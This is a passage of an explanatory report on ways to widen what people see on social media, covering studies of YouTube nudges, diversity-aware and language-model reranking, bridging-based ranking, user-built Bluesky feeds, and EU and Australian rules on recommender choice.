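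*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that changes to platforms' design or regulation may remain ineffective without agreement on cause and effect. To study society-wide effects, such as those of bots, researchers need to compare whole communities. Such comparisons are possible whenever a platform introduces a new algorithm in one country before another, but outsiders can make them only if the company discloses when and where it made the change. Bagchi and colleagues note that the exact timing and effects of most of Meta's 63 emergency changes are still not public.

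## Ways to widen what people see

A platform can widen what people see by changing the records its recommender learns from, how the recommender scores posts, or how much control users have. Researchers have tested all three, and some governments now require platforms to offer users a choice.

### Changing the recommender's input

*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of getting people to watch more news. One altered the viewing history that YouTube learns from, and the other reminded people why news matters. The researchers recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users in the United States, who kept a browser extension installed for four weeks between November 2022 and January 2023.

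In the first week, the extension only recorded activity. For the next two weeks, it acted in effect as a bot on the accounts of one group, playing a news video in a background tab every ten minutes while the browser was open. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of news, with a link to YouTube's news section, and a third group saw no change. The analysis covers the 1,188 people who watched enough videos.

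| Share that was news | Background videos | Banner | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, week 1 | 7.9% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Recommended, weeks 2–3 | 16.4% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Watched, week 1 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Watched, weeks 2–3 | 18.7% | 4.3% | 3.6% |

The background videos quadrupled the share of news that people watched, while the banner had no detectable effect. When videos are sorted into two topics, news and everything else, the entropy of viewing in the background-video group rose from 0.26 bits to 0.69. Only 12.7 per cent of the people who saw the banner clicked its news button. Most participants already agreed that news was important, so they learned little from the banner's reminder.

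The extra news also made people's political viewing less one-sided. A quarter of the background videos came from left-leaning channels, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from the centre. On a scale where zero is neutral and positive numbers are conservative, the average video watched by very conservative participants moved from 0.59 to 0.46 after the intervention. The average video recommended to them moved from 0.35 to 0.24, so they still chose more conservative videos than YouTube recommended. An average nearer zero can mean either more moderate videos or a wider mix from both sides.

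In the week after the background videos stopped, news still made up 19 per cent of this group's recommendations and 8.7 per cent of what they watched. Yu and colleagues attribute part of the effect to a reinforcing loop, but their estimates suggest a weak one. A one-percentage-point rise in recommended news increased news viewing by 0.16 points, and a one-point rise in news viewing increased recommendations by 0.02 points. A one-point rise in recommended news would therefore lead, through viewing, to a further rise of only about 0.003 points. The lasting effect more likely came from the news videos still in people's viewing histories.

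The intervention did not reduce YouTube use, and people in the background-video group were active on slightly more days than the comparison group. Watching more news had no measurable effect on political participation, beliefs or polarisation. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on viewing because the researchers related attitudes to how much news people watched, rather than comparing the randomly assigned groups. Two weeks may also be too short for such effects to appear. The background videos all came from the same 39 news organisations, so people's viewing may have become more alike, but the study did not measure this.

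A platform can also remove misleading signals from its records. One way is to multiply each account's influence by the probability that it belongs to a human. In the earlier example of collaborative filtering, a bot whose record matched Tom's perfectly raised the prediction for a post from 0 to 0.5. If the platform gives that account a 90 per cent chance of being a bot, its weight drops from 1 to 0.1, and the prediction becomes

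(0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.09

Mistaking a real person for a bot has the opposite effect. Suppose the detector gives Ana the same 90 per cent probability of being a bot. Her like on Maya's photograph then counts for a tenth as much, and the prediction for Tom falls from 0.8 to 0.29. He may never see the photograph, even though the detector hasn't classified him or Maya as a bot. Discounting could therefore narrow feeds in communities whose members the detector often misjudges. The CoSimRec simulations assumed perfect detection, so they did not include this problem.

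### Adding variety to the score

A recommender can choose posts one at a time and lower the score of any post that resembles those it has already chosen. A common formula, known as maximal marginal relevance, is

score(*i*) = λ × relevance(*i*) − (1 − λ) × similarity(*i*)

where similarity(*i*) is the post's similarity to the closest match among the posts already chosen, and λ sets how much relevance counts. Suppose Tom's feed has room for two of these three posts, and λ is 0.7:

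| Post | Relevance | Similarity to the first racing frame | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First racing frame | 0.90 | – | Already chosen |
| Second racing frame | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.595 − 0.27 = 0.325 |
| Tomato plants | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39 |

The first racing frame goes in because it has the highest relevance and there is nothing yet to compare it with. The tomato plants then score higher than the second racing frame, though the second frame would score higher if λ were above about 0.76.

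If relevance is the chance of a click, choosing the tomatoes lowers the expected number of clicks from 1.75 to 1.5. The real loss may be smaller, because Tom's interest in a second racing frame probably drops once he has seen the first. The formula also can't add variety if retrieval has found only racing bicycles.

The result depends on how the software measures similarity. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) compared videos by their embeddings. Viewing histories of one-sided abortion videos had a similarity of 0.61 to abortion videos from the opposing side, but 0.33 to videos from the same side on other subjects. Immigration and elections showed the same pattern. A variety formula using these embeddings would therefore penalise an opposing video on the same subject more than a video from the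 viewer's own side on another subject. People would see more subjects but could see fewer opinions on each.

A language model can instead follow a written instruction about which kind of variety to add. Ghasemian and colleagues tested this on 9,848 stretches of real YouTube viewing by 97 Americans. Each stretch consisted of ten videos the person had watched and the 30 that YouTube's sidebar recommended next, which the researchers had recorded with automated accounts. Three language models reordered the 30 videos under two different instructions. In one, the researchers told the models only to match the person's recent viewing. In the other, they told them to keep the list relevant, broaden its topics and political views, and move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

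The main analysis covers right-leaning viewing, because the data contained too little left-leaning material. With the first instruction, the top recommendations matched people's interests more closely but became politically narrower. The entropy of political leanings in the top ten was 1.51 in YouTube's own order and fell by 0.17 to 0.26, depending on the model. The second instruction reversed most of that loss, but none of the models produced a significantly wider political range than YouTube's own order.

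The second instruction had a clearer effect on conspiratorial and extreme videos. They made up 20 per cent of the top five in YouTube's order and 10 to 15 per cent after reranking, with higher places given more weight. The reranked lists matched people's interests less well than those from the first instruction, but at least as well as YouTube's. No real users saw the new lists, so the study can't show whether people would have watched the top videos or scrolled past them.

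### Ranking by approval across divides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides of a divide approve of. Suppose 80 per cent of cyclists and 10 per cent of drivers like one post about a cycle lane, while 40 per cent of each group like another. If the groups are the same size, the first post gets more likes overall, 45 per cent against 40. A ranking that uses the lower of the two groups' figures ranks the second post higher, 40 per cent against 10. This makes it harder for one large or noisy group to push its favourites to the top.

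Bridging does not necessarily increase the variety of what people see. If cyclists and drivers both like posts about repairing potholes, everyone may see those posts, while a minority's unpopular argument may disappear from both groups' feeds. Bridging is meant to reduce hostility, and the largest published trial mainly tested whether it does.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, during and after the US presidential election. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers. A browser extension changed the feeds of people who used these sites on a computer. The study covered 9,386 people, including a comparison group whose feeds kept the platforms' own ranking.

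| Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|
| Move up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| The same, and move down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of the parties | Not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would value | Not significant |
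| Add news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

The fourth ranking is closest to the definition of bridging, but it relied on a language model's predictions of what each side would value rather than on people's actual approval. Its effect was not significant, though the estimates for all five rankings pointed toward less polarisation. Taken together, the rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, because people felt warmer toward the other side and cooler toward their own.

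This is close to the two-point shift in the ten-day experiment on X, which makes it more believable. But Stray and colleagues measured ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one result being significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The rankings had no significant effect on empathy, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, and even the people who received extra news did not know more about it.

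Across all five rankings, the time people spent on the platforms changed little. They spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so a platform's current ranking is not always the one that keeps people there longest. Users reported slightly worse experiences, especially with the rankings that added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. These rankings inserted material from accounts people did not follow, which may have displaced posts they valued.

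Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, since authors would then have a reason to write less divisive posts. The effect may also have been limited because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. The paper leaves it to a companion study to report how much political and toxic material participants saw, so it does not establish how much the rankings widened anyone's feed.

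### Letting users choose the ranking

A chronological feed is the simplest alternative because it requires no predictions, but it gives more space to accounts that post often. In the earlier example, five activists who each posted ten times a day took up a third of Tom's chronological feed, although they were fewer than 5 per cent of the accounts he followed. A limit of two posts a day from each account would reduce their share to 10 of 110 posts, or 9 per cent, and would also require no predictions.

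People also use chronological feeds less. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer posts per day in November 2021. When Meta tested partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. These are large losses for a company that sells advertising, but the effect on users is harder to judge because some would like to spend less time scrolling.

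The feeds people say they prefer seem to conflict with how they behave. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, notes that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm, yet engage less when they get one. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* suggests that the people who say they want such a feed and the people who engage less with it are partly different people. Among Americans in general, 46 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users the figures were 38 and 44 per cent.

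Heavy users count for more in a platform's total viewing time than in a poll. Suppose a fifth of users spend three hours a day on a platform and the rest spend half an hour. The heavy users then account for 60 per cent of the time. A change that most people want could therefore leave most viewing unchanged. The poll also can't show whether these people use social media heavily because they like the algorithm or came to like it through heavy use. Switching long-time users of X's algorithm to a chronological feed did not change their political attitudes, so the setting alone may have little effect on them.

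Researchers at Princeton University designed Bonsai to give people more control than a single switch. It builds feeds for the social network Bluesky from a description in the user's own words. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and preferences, which the user can edit. The software then gathers posts, and the model scores each from 0 to 10 by how well it fits. The software orders the posts by a mix of relevance, recency and popularity that the user chooses. Bots could still influence the popularity measure, which counts likes, reposts and replies.

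El Malki and colleagues tested Bonsai with 15 people, 14 of them academics, for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. The participants built 36 feeds, 20 of which covered more than one topic. Several found accounts and newspapers they would not otherwise have seen. Others liked being able to react to posts without worrying that the algorithm would show them more of the same. In a separate check of 14 feeds, reviewers judged 70 per cent of posts relevant to the user's request and said that 7 per cent should have been excluded.

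The main drawback was the effort required. Four participants worked at improving their feeds and thought it worthwhile, five made few changes after a good start, and six were disappointed by their first feed and either gave up on it or built another. One of the satisfied users still complained, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control". Some people found it hard to describe what they wanted, such as posts that matched their sense of humour. The sample is too small and unusual to predict how many people would use such a tool, and the study did not compare the variety of Bonsai feeds with that of ordinary ones.

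Choosing from ready-made rankings would take less work than writing instructions from scratch. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Someone could try several rankings before settling on one. But the rankings still depend on what a language model classifies as wise or useful.

### Laws on recommender choice

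The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each of their recommenders, at least one option that is not based on profiling. This option does not have to be the default or chronological. A list of the most popular videos in a country would qualify, although it would replace personalised recommendations with the same videos for everyone who chose it.

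The European Commission can fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. In October 2024, it opened an investigation of the shopping platform Temu that covered, among other things, the duty to offer a recommender without profiling. Private groups can also go to national courts. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, won a case against Meta in an Amsterdam court in October 2025. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but people had trouble finding them, and the apps kept returning to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and lasting choice, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

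The Dutch case shows why the default matters, since a person who has to choose the same feed every time they open an app will probably stop trying. Even a lasting setting helps only people who look for it. About a quarter of the active users in the seven-week experiment on X had already chosen the chronological feed, but the figure may be lower elsewhere.

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister and communications minister announced a draft law that would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed, either personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow (Albanese and Wells, *My feed, My Way*). Parliament approved the legal framework on 25 November, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The wider law, which requires digital services to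 protect users from serious harm, has a 12-month transition. Penalties for breaching this duty can reach A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The minister still has to specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work.

The plan lets each user choose the default and, as GeekRadar points out, does not say how platforms must order posts from followed accounts. Platforms could still rank these posts by predicted engagement, so the plan falls short of the move to chronological defaults that Hutchinson described in September. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred people to get algorithmic recommendations only if they asked for them.

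Either version could make some feeds narrower. If Tom follows only 50 cycling accounts, a feed limited to those accounts will be entirely about cycling, while recommendations might have included some gardening posts. The Australian choice gives people more control over where the posts they see come from, but whether their feeds become more varied depends on whom they follow.

### Deciding which variety counts

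Anyone who tries to increase variety has to define it. Yu and colleagues wanted people to see more news, so they selected organisations that a ratings company, Ad Fontes Media, considered reliable and fairly balanced. They defend promoting news by comparing it to healthy food and entertainment to ice cream, and acknowledge that critics may dispute whether citizens should watch news at all. A football fan who starts watching opera also sees more variety, but would not count as a success in the study.

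The same difficulty affects the labels behind automated rankings. Two research assistants whom Ghasemian and colleagues asked to identify conspiratorial or extreme videos agreed only moderately. The researchers' final human judgements matched the language model's label for 62 per cent of the videos it flagged. A platform that hid everything the model flagged would hide many videos that people did not consider conspiratorial or extreme. Moving flagged videos down, as the reranking instruction did, makes each mistake less serious but does not remove it.

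Governments face more suspicion than researchers when they make these decisions. Albanese described the Australian plan as giving control to people rather than to the government. The opposition argued in Henderson, Taylor and Canavan's *Coalition opposes Labor’s Digital Duty of Care bill in its current form* that the draft gave the communications minister too much power and offered too little protection for free speech and journalism. This objection applies more to the rules on harmful material than to the choice of feed. A law would need an official definition of balanced news to require balanced recommendations, but not to let people turn recommendations off.

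Leaving the decision to users avoids that problem, but they may not choose variety. One Bonsai participant asked for trustworthy and neutral sources, then added that a little liberal bias was fine but conservative outlets were not. Another said people also create echo chambers in ordinary feeds, but that writing the rules down felt bad.
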